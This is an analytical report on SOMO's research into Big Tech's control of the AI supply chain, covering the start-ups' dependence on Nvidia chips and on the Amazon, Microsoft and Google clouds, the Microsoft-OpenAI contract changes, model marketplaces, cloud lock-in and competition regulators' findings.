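# SOMO's research on Big Tech control of the AI supply chain

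## What SOMO studied and how it counted dependence

SOMO, the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations, is a non-profit research organisation in Amsterdam that investigates large companies and argues for limits on their power. On 7 July 2025 its researcher Margarida Silva published *The real winners of the AI Race*, a study of the twelve most valuable start-ups in generative AI, which produces text, images, code, audio and video. Silva found that most of them depend on Nvidia for chips and on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for computing power and access to customers. Governments and commentators often treat such start-ups, among them OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and the French company Mistral, as national champions that could challenge the largest technology firms. In *Brussels AI ambitions risk fuelling Big Tech dominance, watchdog warns*, Silva told the Euronews reporter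 Romane Armangau that the start-ups "look like fresh challengers" but rely on what the four larger companies have built.

How far that finding holds depends on which start-ups SOMO picked and what it accepted as evidence of dependence.

### The organisation and its turn to AI

According to SOMO's *FAQs*, several Dutch organisations and sympathisers founded it in 1973, after the violent overthrow of Chile's president, Salvador Allende, led to wide criticism of multinationals with interests in the country. Its first job was to monitor multinationals in what was then called the Third World. SOMO's *About us* gives its present aim as "transforming the economic system by restraining corporate power", so it openly campaigns as well as doing research.

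SOMO gets most of its money from governments and private foundations. In *Funders*, it lists the foreign ministries of the Netherlands and Finland, the Dutch postcode lottery, the Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundations, and says it does not accept money from corporations or development banks. InfluenceWatch puts SOMO's 2024 revenue at about €8.7 million in *Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations*, a profile critical of SOMO's politics. Some of the funding is not tied to a particular study. In 2022, for example, SOMO announced $1,395,000 from the Ford Foundation under a scheme that pays for general running costs.

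Silva had already published on Amazon's dominance as a marketplace in Europe and on Big Tech's resistance to the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that puts special duties on platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. The AI work came out of a European AI & Society Fund fellowship, which the Open Society Foundations supported (*Global Fellowship Program on AI & Market Power*, 2024). Fellows could apply for up to $70,000 (*Call for proposals*, 2024). The fund describes Silva's project as applying "follow the money" techniques from corporate investigation to generative AI start-ups to find chokepoints that Big Tech had created (*Margarida Silva*).

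Both the funder and the researcher therefore expected to find concentration before the work began. That is no reason to doubt the counts, since anyone can check whether Mistral sells its models through Microsoft's cloud, but it probably shaped what SOMO chose to count. The study counts the start-ups' ties to large firms but doesn't measure how much the large firms need the start-ups. The European AI & Society Fund's *AI & Market Power*, the fellowship programme's joint summary, reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google control the cloud level and dominate the distribution of models. It isn't independent confirmation, because it draws on eight fellowship teams, including Silva's.

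### From chip to customer

SOMO uses "value chain" to mean the inputs and steps behind an AI product. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) divides this chain into five levels. Chips are at the bottom. The second level is infrastructure, chiefly data centres and the cloud services that rent out their computing power. The third is data and the tools for preparing it. These feed the fourth level, foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The top level is applications, the products that people use.

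OpenAI's GPT models passed through all five. Nvidia designs the graphics chips, and OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 of them for GPT-3. Microsoft supplied the infrastructure. OpenAI then trained the model by adjusting its internal numbers until it could predict patterns in a very large amount of data. Developers also need people to label and clean data and to test the results, and they often hire them through outside contractors. The model still needs chips after training, because each answer to a user takes new computation, called inference. Customers could use GPT models through OpenAI's own ChatGPT. Businesses that wanted to build a model into their own software could also get access through Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Microsoft had obtained the exclusive right to sell that access in return for the infrastructure.

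Microsoft thus appears twice in the chain, below the model as a supplier and above it as a seller. This is why SOMO counts infrastructure and sales separately and worries about firms that operate at several levels.

Which firms span the supply chain depends on the definition. The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (2025), places only Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, across the entire chain, with Amazon, Apple, Meta and Nvidia at certain levels. Frost and colleagues place all six firms at all or most levels, partly because they also count what a firm builds for its own use. They agree with SOMO that, at the end of 2025, the start-ups OpenAI and Anthropic were at the frontier of model development but had little presence as sellers of chips or cloud services.

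### The sample and the evidence

SOMO mapped five components of each start-up's operations: chips, infrastructure, data sources, data workers and capital. The July 2025 article reports on the first two and adds the platforms through which the start-ups sell. It discusses data workers briefly, without a count, and covers capital mainly through particular deals, such as Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic.

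The article names eight of the twelve firms: OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Elon Musk's xAI, Hugging Face, the German company Aleph Alpha, Inflection and Adept. The Canadian company Cohere is a likely ninth, because the article groups it with OpenAI and Mistral as a start-up that governments support. The article does not name the others, so readers cannot use it alone to check the counts firm by firm.

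SOMO used mostly public evidence from company announcements, annual reports, the findings of competition authorities and research by other non-profits. It also put questions to companies, under a code of conduct that includes a right of reply. SOMO argues that large firms offer money or cheap computing power in exchange for rights over a start-up's models, and it cites the early access to Anthropic's models that Amazon's customers receive. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed this, replying that the companies had agreed the investment and the early access separately. SOMO printed the reply, which affects its explanation of one of the counts but not the counts themselves.

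### What the three counts measure

| What SOMO counted | Start-ups | Exceptions that the article identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Uses Nvidia chips | 11 of 12 | None by name |
| Relies on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for infrastructure | 10 of 12 | Aleph Alpha, judging by its suppliers |
| Offers its models on an Amazon, Microsoft or Google platform | 9 of 12 | Aleph Alpha, Inflection, Adept |

Each count rests on a yes-or-no question, and the answers show which start-ups were exposed. If Nvidia raised its prices or ran short of chips, eleven of the twelve would be affected. Together, the counts show that all twelve had at least one tie to the four companies. Nine were on the platforms. Inflection and Adept were not, but they had used Microsoft's infrastructure, as Microsoft stated in its 2023 annual report. Aleph Alpha avoided the three cloud providers but bought Nvidia chips.

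SOMO's counts don't measure how heavily each start-up depends on a supplier. Aleph Alpha trained its Luminous Supreme model on 512 Nvidia chips, about a twentieth of the number reported for GPT-3, yet each company adds one to the total. The infrastructure count has the same problem. SOMO describes three start-ups that tried alternatives to renting from the large clouds. Aleph Alpha built a modest data centre and added capacity from Oracle and two other suppliers. xAI bought its own chips, rented some capacity from Amazon and Oracle, and later built a very large data centre in Memphis. Hugging Face trained its Bloom model on a French public supercomputer, though it used Amazon for another model, StarCoder. If SOMO had excluded all three, the count could be no higher than nine. It is ten, so SOMO must have counted xAI or Hugging Face, or both, as relying on the large clouds. A company that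 rents part of what it needs can therefore count the same as one that rents everything.

The counts also don't measure bargaining power. The second and third group Amazon, Microsoft and Google together, and a start-up evidently needs only one of them to qualify. But a start-up that can negotiate with all three is in a better position than one whose contract binds it to a single supplier. OpenAI's first agreement with Microsoft barred it from seeking extra cloud infrastructure elsewhere, while a later version gave Microsoft only the first chance to supply it. OpenAI would count as dependent under either agreement. A list of suppliers also doesn't show how easily a start-up could switch, which depends on software, contracts and the cost of moving data.

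### Recounting Inflection and Adept

In SOMO's third count, three firms, a quarter of the sample, had no models on the platforms, which makes this look like the weakest of its results. But two of those firms, Inflection and Adept, are poor examples of independence. Their models were missing because Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's employees and Amazon most of Adept's, in deals that also gave these platform owners the start-ups' technology.

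If Inflection and Adept count as dependent, the share rises from 9 of 12 start-ups (75%) to 11 of 12 (92%). That count would combine start-ups that sell through the three companies with those that have lost most of their staff to one of them. Dropping Inflection and Adept from the sample, as no longer really independent, would avoid mixing the two criteria and give 9 of 10. Both shares are higher than the one SOMO published.

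The remaining exception is Aleph Alpha. Its chief executive told an interviewer that the economics of building large models were hard to justify, and the company stopped pursuing them. One case is not enough to show that staying off the platforms caused this, but the article gives no example of a start-up that was building large models in mid-2025 and selling them without the three cloud companies.

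### How far twelve firms can stand for the rest

SOMO's sample had twelve companies, so reclassifying one changes a result by about eight percentage points. SOMO also did not choose the companies at random, so the percentages cannot be reliably generalised to all AI start-ups. By comparison, *European AI Competitiveness Beyond Frontier Models*, from the European think tank interface, covers 24,468 active AI start-ups in the EU, Switzerland, the UK and the United States, and concentrates on applied markets such as healthcare and manufacturing.

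Choosing start-ups by valuation probably tilts the sample towards dependence. The most valuable model developers tend to need the most computing power, and a large investment from Amazon or Microsoft can itself raise a start-up's valuation. This bias matters less for SOMO's purpose, because SOMO was testing the claim that the leading start-ups can challenge Big Tech and so needed to examine those companies.

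The date of the count matters more, because by July 2025 Inflection and Adept had already lost most of their staff and Aleph Alpha had changed its business, so a quarter of the sample were no longer rising model developers. Frost and colleagues place OpenAI and Anthropic among the twenty most valuable AI firms at the end of 2025, and report that both were building up computing capacity through partnerships and investment deals. A count from mid-2025 cannot show whether such deals weaken existing ties or create new ones.

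Larger databases avoid some of these problems but have others. In *The geography of AI firms*, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) built one for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. They started with firms listed under three industry tags in PitchBook, a commercial database of companies. They used a language model, GPT-5 Pro, to separate firms that produce AI from those that only use it, based on each company's description, and then checked the results by hand. They dropped every firm worth $500 million or less, which left 1,246 firms in 32 economies, including nearly 700 in the United States and around 250 in China. They assigned each firm a primary level in the five-level chain and, where appropriate, a secondary one.

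This corrects for SOMO's narrow geographic coverage. SOMO's article names no Chinese firms in its sample, and China has large integrated firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, so SOMO's result should not be applied to developers there. But the BIS database records only where a firm sits in the chain and who invests in whom, not who supplies whom, so it cannot be used to confirm or refute SOMO's counts. It also has the faults of its source, PitchBook. *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?*, from the European digital rights network EDRi, notes that PitchBook and its rivals depend on self-reporting, use different methods and charge more than most civil society groups can afford.

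*Methodology for EU AI Startup Market Analysis*, from the AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, describes the study most similar to SOMO's. That study covers eleven European companies, two of which, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, are also in SOMO's sample, and uses data up to September 2024. The researchers first used public sources to find out where each company got its computing power, then looked up which chips those providers ran. The second step can reveal a start-up's dependence on a chipmaker even when it exists only through the start-up's cloud provider.

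AI Now acknowledges that it often could not tell how much of a provider's computing cluster consisted of a particular chip, and that it may have missed some providers. It expected any missing providers to use the same hardware as the rest, which is plausible but assumes part of what the exercise was meant to find out. Its funding estimates also need care, because it split each investment round equally among the investors. In a $100 million round with ten investors, each is credited with $10 million, although AI Now says a lead investor typically commits between 20% and 50%.

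The valuation cutoff a study uses can also affect its results. AI Now puts Aleph Alpha's valuation at $490 million, just under the BIS threshold and well below the $2 billion it lists for the German translation company DeepL. At that valuation, the BIS study would have excluded the only company in SOMO's sample that had avoided all three large clouds.

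## Chips and computing power

SOMO found that 11 of 12 start-ups relied on Nvidia and 10 of 12 relied on the three large cloud providers. It counted the two separately, although a start-up that rents from a cloud provider often relies on Nvidia as well. xAI bought much of its own hardware, which reduced its need for the cloud companies but left it just as reliant on Nvidia. A start-up that rents chips designed by Google is less reliant on Nvidia but still depends on a cloud provider.

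### Nvidia's chips and software

Training a large model takes an enormous number of similar calculations, and a graphics chip (GPU) can do many of them at the same time. One company told the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, that training would take 1,000 times as long without GPUs. Nvidia designs most GPUs. SOMO puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at between 80% and 95%, and the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* puts it at over 80%.

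The OECD's figure covers only GPUs, so it leaves out the specialised chips that Google and Amazon design, largely for their own data centres. The figure would hardly change if a developer moved all its work from Nvidia's chips to Google's. It is good evidence that Nvidia has no strong rival in GPUs, but weaker evidence that developers have no alternative to Nvidia.

SOMO attributes Nvidia's lead partly to CUDA, the software that runs programs on its chips. AI developers rarely program a chip directly. Their code uses general software libraries that pass calculations to CUDA, which distributes them across the chip. CUDA works only with Nvidia's hardware, so a developer switching to another chip needs libraries that run equally well on it and must retest its own code. AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, offers a similar system called ROCm, but a respondent to the French authority's 2024 consultation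 described its use as very marginal. CUDA's advantage tends to reinforce itself, because developers prefer the system with the most tools and toolmakers prefer the one with the most developers. Large customers may be able to overcome this. The OECD notes that AMD has since announced a supply deal with OpenAI.

### The French investigation

In its June 2024 opinion on generative AI, the French competition authority wrote that Nvidia "appears to have a dominant position" in the components needed to train foundation models. SOMO reports the authority's warning that this could allow Nvidia to fix prices, limit production, impose unfair conditions and discriminate between customers. In slides for the press, the Autorité de la concurrence (2024) listed these among the risks it had identified, but the opinion takes them from a study by the start-up association France Digitale, based on interviews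 with about 40 companies. These were fears among companies in the sector, and the opinion does not establish that Nvidia did any of these things. The opinion was an analysis of the sector rather than a ruling, and competition law punishes a company with a dominant position only if it abuses that position.

The French competition authority is investigating Nvidia's conduct separately. It raided the company's French offices in September 2023 (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). In July 2024 its president, Benoît Cœuré, confirmed the investigation and said that Nvidia would face charges "if the investigation is fruitful" (Patton, 2024, *French competition authority confirms investigation into Nvidia*). On 9 July 2026 its general rapporteur, Umberto Berkani, told reporters that the investigation was nearing its end.

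According to Reuters' *French competition authority's Nvidia probe nearing end*, the investigators must either close the case or issue a statement of objections, which would mean they have found enough grounds to proceed. Nvidia could then respond before the authority's board made a final ruling. The authority appears to have announced neither step by early December 2026. More than three years after the raid, the case has neither proved abuse nor cleared Nvidia.

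### Three ways to get computing power

A start-up can buy chips, use a public supercomputer or rent from a cloud provider. Buying is expensive. In 2024 a company told the French authority that Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for AI, cost between €30,000 and €40,000. At that price, a cluster of 512 chips, the number Aleph Alpha used for Luminous Supreme, would cost about €15 million to €20 million. The 10,000 chips reportedly used for GPT-3 would cost €300 million to €400 million. Both models were trained on older chips. The buyer must also pay for buildings, electricity and cooling, and newer chips can soon make the purchase obsolete.

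xAI, with its Memphis data centre, is the only start-up in SOMO's account that bought on a very large scale. Elon Musk used his ownership of X and Tesla to get hold of the chips, which few founders could do. Aleph Alpha supplemented its modest data centre with capacity rented from Oracle, Hewlett-Packard Enterprise and the German provider Stackit.

Hugging Face's Bloom was the only model in SOMO's sample trained on public infrastructure, the Jean Zay supercomputer, which the French government provided and subsidised. Researchers have historically used such machines for scientific computing and now also use them for AI, according to the summary of a 2024 opinion by the Autorité de la concurrence. The authority would like to open them to companies for a fee, under certain conditions. Public machines could help a start-up train a model, but a shared research computer seems unlikely to be able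 to serve millions of customers around the clock.

SOMO concludes that only smaller projects, or start-ups owned by the world's richest man, have alternatives to the large clouds. That description fits Aleph Alpha and xAI better than Bloom, which had 176 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), slightly more than GPT-3. Bloom was limited more by access to the machine it was trained on than by the size of the project.

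Most start-ups rent computing power to avoid the initial investment, pay only for what they use and get new chips sooner. Cloud companies also offer free credits. The French authority found that Google offered AI start-ups up to $350,000 over two years, $150,000 more than it offered other start-ups, and that Amazon offered up to $300,000 in extra credits to those using its own AI chips. The authority worried that start-ups would choose a provider for its credits and then find it costly to leave. French law now limits such credits to one year and forbids exclusivity clauses in them.

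Cloud credits matter most to small companies. Google's maximum credit would have bought about ten H100s, so credits can't explain why the most valuable start-ups rent computing power. For those start-ups, SOMO points to discounts on multi-year contracts and to partnerships. For example, Microsoft's investment in Mistral came with a commitment to use Microsoft's cloud.

The large providers can make these offers because they have already built the data centres. SOMO puts the combined spending of Amazon, Google and Microsoft on land, buildings and equipment at €671.96 billion from 2015 to 2024, and attributes most of the recent increase to AI. The total is not a measure of AI spending, because much of it predates the generative AI boom and, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, a large minority of Amazon's capital spending goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure.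 But spending has risen so fast that the ten-year total now understates what a competitor would have to match. Epoch puts capital spending in 2025 at about $110 billion for Microsoft and $90 billion for Google. Together, they spent more than twice as much that year as all three companies averaged a year from 2015 to 2024.

Start-ups can also rent from smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, such as CoreWeave. SOMO cites the UK competition authority's view that these companies had too little capacity to affect the position of the large providers. According to the AI Now Institute, CoreWeave depended almost entirely on large technology companies such as Microsoft for its business. CoreWeave also has close ties to Nvidia, which has invested in it. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (August 2026) reported that Nvidia's schemes to help such companies finance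 purchases of its chips could expose it to an antitrust suit. Renting from these companies may make a start-up less dependent on Amazon or Microsoft, but it also brings Nvidia more business.

### Public money for national champions

The United States, France and Canada have all announced public support for private investment in AI data centres. SOMO argues that this may strengthen the companies that the "national champions" are supposed to challenge. Computing power is expensive, so a government that helps a start-up pay for it also helps whoever supplies the chips and data centres. The start-ups that SOMO connects with these policies, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, all have close ties to Big Tech. Public support may also directly benefit a supplier's partner, such as the Microsoft-backed company G42, which SOMO says is building a data centre in France with government support. The French government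 also wanted to help very large data centres by letting them bypass local administrations and some environmental requirements.

SOMO doesn't trace how much public money reaches the suppliers, so this is an inference about where the money is likely to go. It seems more convincing for Nvidia than for the cloud companies. If a state pays for a domestic data centre, local start-ups have less need to rent from Amazon or Microsoft, but the data centre still needs chips. For example, Euronews' *France carves its own path in AI race with Nvidia's help* (2026) describes how France's attempt at independence from the American and Chinese race relies on an American chip company.

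A public supercomputer that start-ups can use for a fee would also need chips, but the state would decide who gets access and on what terms, while a subsidy for renting computing power leaves those decisions to the cloud provider.

### Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

A start-up's terms for renting computing power can change a great deal even when its supplier stays the same, as they did in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI.

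Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). Under the original terms, Microsoft provided computing power in return for exclusive rights to sell access to the GPT models. OpenAI could not rent computing power from anyone else, so it had to wait if Microsoft was slow to build more.

By the time of SOMO's study, the companies had replaced this ban with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could use another provider if Microsoft turned down a request. This protected OpenAI against shortages but strengthened its bargaining position less, since a rival provider had little reason to work on an offer that Microsoft could pre-empt. Other companies could still build OpenAI's models into their software only through Azure, and Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue, as AI Now describes.

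The companies dropped the right of first refusal in October 2025. By then, OpenAI could run some products on any cloud, but products that gave other companies' software access to its models still had to run on Azure, except for US national security customers.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement on 27 April 2026 to let OpenAI serve all its products to customers through any cloud provider, according to OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*. Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and products appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot, and chooses not to, support what the products need. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

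Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft through 2030, up to a fixed total, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. Ars Technica reports that the rate is still 20%. In July 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) described the partnership as revised "again", but the main change it reported, the end of exclusivity, was already part of the April agreement. The April terms therefore appear to be in force in late 2026.

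SOMO's description of the contract was accurate in July 2025 but is now out of date. Microsoft can no longer prevent OpenAI from buying or selling elsewhere. It still profits when OpenAI grows and can use OpenAI's technology in its own products.

### Who owns the chips

Cloud companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates their purchases from Nvidia's statements about its customers, analysts' figures and the companies' capital spending. It attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025 to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, and about 9% each to Amazon and Google. The three large cloud providers, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, together account for roughly 39%.

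About two fifths of Nvidia's sales went to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which is a large share for three customers but leaves most sales to others. Epoch estimates Oracle's share at 7% to 8%, close to Amazon's and Google's, and describes it as one of OpenAI's major suppliers through Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. SOMO names Oracle among the four providers used most often by the start-ups it studied, but leaves it out of the headline count. Counting only Amazon, Microsoft and Google was reasonable in mid-2025 but is harder to defend now. In the quarter ending in January 2026, customers outside Nvidia's five largest led the growth in its data centre revenue.

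Nvidia's sales don't account for all the computing power that the cloud companies own. Google spent about $12–13 billion on its own chips in 2025, and Amazon also has a large chip programme. Epoch's estimates count chips by owner rather than user, so a chip that runs OpenAI's models in a Microsoft data centre counts as Microsoft's. Among leading model developers outside the large technology companies, Epoch separately estimates the Nvidia chips of only xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. This fits SOMO's finding that start-ups mostly rent computing power, although Epoch's "Other" category could include purchases by other start-ups.

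Some of the start-ups SOMO studied used chips from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or the smaller designer Cerebras. SOMO judged that these chips complemented Nvidia's rather than replacing them. Industry-wide evidence up to the end of 2025 mostly supports this. Google and Amazon were still buying Nvidia chips in large quantities while they expanded production of their own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks high-bandwidth memory, which all the leading AI chips use. Nvidia's share of world consumption of this memory rose from roughly 45% in early 2024 to over 75% in late 2025. Part of that rise came from US export controls, which cut off Chinese buyers, and from newer chips that carry more memory. Still, Nvidia's share would probably have fallen if Google's and Amazon's chips had been displacing its own on a large scale.

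Individual developers may be moving away from Nvidia faster than the industry as a whole. In April 2026 Epoch noted that Broadcom, Google's partner in making its chips, planned to begin selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic. According to the OECD, cloud companies had typically offered their own chips only through their own clouds, so a start-up could avoid Nvidia only by relying more on a cloud provider. Buying Google's chips would let Anthropic avoid both Nvidia and renting from a cloud provider, but it would also tie more of Anthropic's work to hardware designed by a competitor.

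A large-scale switch to rival chips would take time because they need many of the same parts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon and joins them to the memory, and those four companies use 80% to 85% of its capacity for this step. Epoch expected the memory shortage to last through 2027.

### How far the suppliers depend on the start-ups

Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 26* (2026), from a website critical of corporate power, reports that Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that the three large cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, supply its computing power and market its products while also competing with it. US rules require companies to disclose the risks to their business, so the acknowledgement doesn't show how likely a supplier is to use its position against Anthropic.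 But even a company expected to be worth well over a trillion dollars, with three suppliers to choose from, has to list them as a risk.

The main objection to SOMO's account is that a customer as large as OpenAI also has power over its suppliers. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports an analysis of Microsoft's filings that found about 70% of the company's AI revenue came from OpenAI. Amazon also has a large exposure to OpenAI. OpenAI had a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business and agreed in February 2026 to add $100 billion over eight years, according to index.vn's *openai and microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*. The addition averages $12.5 billion a year. A supplier has to build data centres before it can collect that money, and it could be left with unused capacity if OpenAI ran out of funds or took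 its business elsewhere.

AI Now accepts that the partnerships have moved from exclusivity towards "mutual dependence", but argues that they still favour the cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are paid for computing power no matter which developer's model a customer prefers. They control the supply if computing power is scarce. If models become more efficient, each answer costs them less to produce, and AI Now expects demand to grow enough to fill their data centres anyway. They also have data, staff and access to customers that providers such as Oracle and CoreWeave can't match. AI Now wrote this in 2025, and some of its evidence, such as Azure's exclusive hold on OpenAI's sales to software developers, no longer applies.

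AI Now's claim that the cloud companies win either way is too strong, because it depends on demand continuing to grow. If it doesn't, the companies that paid for the data centres will bear much of the loss, and Microsoft's share would be larger because it relies on OpenAI. AI Now is more persuasive on what would happen if a single partnership broke down. OpenAI accounts for most of Microsoft's AI revenue, but Microsoft also has a very large software business. Microsoft would keep its chips and could rent them to someone else as long as computing power remained scarce. OpenAI would have to find replacement capacity in the same tight market before it could train new models or serve all its users.

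## Selling models through cloud platforms

Model developers need customers as well as computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell other companies' models alongside their own to the businesses and public bodies that already use their cloud platforms. Nine of the twelve start-ups SOMO studied had put models on at least one of these platforms.

### How a model marketplace works

All but one of the start-ups SOMO studied were trying to sell direct access to their models, so that customers could adapt them to their own work. A developer can sell this access itself or supply the model to a marketplace such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex or the one in Microsoft's Azure. In a marketplace, the cloud provider runs the model in its data centres. A customer chooses a model from the catalogue, sends it requests from software that may already run in the same cloud, and pays through an existing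 account. The marketplace also offers tools for fine-tuning, or training the model further on the customer's own examples.

The cloud provider earns money from the model's use and may also sell the customer storage, databases and security. SOMO reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found the large cloud companies using models to attract customers and sell them related services. The CMA also saw internal documents showing rapid growth in the AI platforms and overall cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This is consistent with models helping to sell other cloud services, although the AI platforms and cloud businesses could have grown together for other reasons.

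A cloud provider can profit from models it doesn't own. According to the AI Now Institute's *Amazon's partnership with Anthropic shows size matters in the AI industry*, Amazon offered models from outside developers, including Anthropic and Cohere, through Bedrock before it had invested heavily in any of them.

This also explains why Microsoft hosts competitors of OpenAI, its most important partner. It rushed to offer models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and later announced that it would host xAI's, although Elon Musk was suing both Microsoft and OpenAI. A customer that can't get DeepSeek on Azure may move the work to Amazon, along with the related data and software. Microsoft may lose some sales of OpenAI's models by hosting DeepSeek, but it keeps the customer. A start-up that sells only models has to earn a return on them. Aleph Alpha's chief executive complained that large technology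 companies did not have to, and could treat models as support for their existing business.

SOMO expects these marketplaces to develop like app stores, whose owners became gatekeepers and could impose high fees and harsh terms. But it gives no figures for what the marketplaces charge developers, and no example of a provider removing a rival's model or making it harder to find.

### The European Parliament's archive

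The European Parliament is SOMO's main example of a cloud contract shaping the choice of model. In October 2024 the Parliament launched "Ask the EP Archives", a tool that answers questions about more than two million official documents dating back to 1952. The tool uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. SOMO writes that the Parliament could choose only among models on Amazon's cloud, because a procurement agreement bound the EU institutions to Amazon.

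SOMO relies here on the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), which obtained documents from the European Parliament through access requests. ICCL's *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025) reports that the Parliament tested Claude and Amazon's model, Titan, using thirty questions in French. The Parliament said it had also used ChatGPT 3.5 but gave ICCL no documents about that test. It bought Bedrock and Claude through the European Commission's contract with Amazon, with the Commission acting as broker.

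The documents ICCL quotes show that the Parliament bought through Amazon and could document tests only of models sold there. None of them states that the contract ruled out other models, and if the Parliament did test ChatGPT 3.5, it considered one that Amazon didn't sell. The documents therefore support a narrower conclusion than ICCL's, which was that the Parliament was "locked into Amazon's Cloud ecosystem".

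The EU institutions could also buy through a system that the European Commission launched in February 2024, eight months before the archive tool appeared. *Commission launches a new procurement process for Cloud Services* (European Commission, 2024) says the system let them hold small competitions and sign contracts with several suppliers. Using another supplier was therefore probably possible, though it would have taken more time and work. An Amazon contract with an estimated value of €550 million can't explain the choice, because the Commission awarded it on 17 December 2024, after the tool appeared, according to *For Christmas, the Commission awarded Amazon a contract for cloud services* (Joron and Sanchez, 2025), a question from two members of the Parliament.

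SOMO's claim that the agreement limited the Parliament to Amazon's catalogue thus goes further than the evidence supports. The example does show that a marketplace is convenient for a buyer but can reduce competition. ICCL found no tender for the tool, so other developers had no opportunity to bid. The Parliament did not choose Amazon's own model, but Amazon still supplied the computing power and had invested in the developer of the model it chose. The Parliament also narrowed its own options, since ICCL criticises it for not testing any alternative to language models.

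The Parliament has since broadened its selection of models. TechRadar's *Parliament has not been immune to AI slop* describes the EPGenAI Hub, a new platform for members and staff that offers models from Meta and Mistral as well as ChatGPT and Claude, using both the Parliament's own infrastructure and external hosting. The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI* reports that the selection is under review because open-source and European models are becoming available through cloud providers that the Commission recently contracted.

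In April 2026, the Commission signed contracts worth €180 million over six years with four groups of providers. That is about a third of the estimated value of the Amazon contract. One of the four groups includes Google Cloud as a partner, according to TechCentral.ie's *European Commission signs up sovereign cloud partners* (2026).

### Why customers find it hard to leave

The Parliament could choose different suppliers for a new project, but moving an existing one is harder. The costs, contracts and technical obstacles that keep a customer from changing supplier are called lock-in. It often begins with the free credits that cloud companies give start-ups. A start-up may have to pay an "egress fee" to move its data out of a cloud. It may also have to rewrite its software, because each cloud has its own databases, security settings and tools.

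These obstacles can also affect which model a customer chooses. Suppose an insurer keeps its claims records on Azure but prefers a model that only Google sells. It could send records to Google whenever it uses the model, paying for the transfers and managing security in two places, or it could move everything to Google. It might be more sensible for the insurer to use a slightly worse model on Azure.

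SOMO cites the French competition authority's finding that Amazon, Google and Microsoft used free credits, high costs and technical difficulties to lock in customers, and its later warning that such practices were intensifying in AI. *Clouded Judgment* (2026) describes similar findings by the UK authorities. The paper comes from the International Center for Law and Economics, an American research group that opposes the EU's plans for cloud companies. In 2023 the UK communications regulator, Ofcom, found that Amazon and Microsoft together had 70% to 80% of the UK cloud market. It identified fees for moving data out, technical barriers and discounts for committed spending as obstacles to switching, but also found strong competition for new customers.

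Ofcom referred the market to the CMA, which concluded in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had significant and entrenched market power. The CMA also found that obstacles to switching and Microsoft's software licences harmed competition. Under those licences, running Windows Server and SQL Server costs much more on a rival cloud than on Azure.

The French and UK competition authorities' findings support SOMO's account of lock-in, but neither authority adopted remedies as strong as SOMO wants. The French authority concluded in 2023 that competition law and the EU's Data Act, then still a proposal, could deal with most of the risks. In the UK, the CMA's inquiry group recommended investigating Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses under a regime similar to the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). In March 2026, the CMA's board instead accepted voluntary commitments on egress fees and interoperability,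 which it can't enforce, and directed its formal investigation at Microsoft's business software.

Egress fees are becoming less of an obstacle. In 2024 Amazon, Google and Microsoft removed or sharply reduced them for customers leaving their clouds, and from 12 January 2027 the Data Act bans charges for switching. But a waiver for departing customers doesn't help an insurer that wants to stay on Azure and use Google's model, and even with a ban on fees, the insurer would still have to rewrite its software.

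### What SOMO's remedies would change

SOMO wants authorities to limit the dominance of cloud companies by regulating them like utilities or splitting them up. It also wants dominant companies to adopt interoperability standards and let customers switch providers easily. It doesn't specify which prices a regulator would control or where authorities would split a company, and the effects would depend heavily on both.

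Under utility-style regulation, a regulator would typically oversee prices and require a company to serve customers on fair terms, as with an electricity network. Amazon could keep Bedrock, its own models and its stake in Anthropic, but it would have less freedom to give one developer better terms than another. It would be difficult for the regulator to set a fair price for computing power because the cost and performance of chips change every year or two.

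Structural separation could require Amazon to give up either its cloud business or both its models and its stakes in model developers. Bedrock's owner would then no longer have an incentive to favour some of the models it sold over others. Separating the cloud business from Amazon's shops would not remove that incentive. The separate cloud company would be just as large, and its customers would still find it hard to leave.

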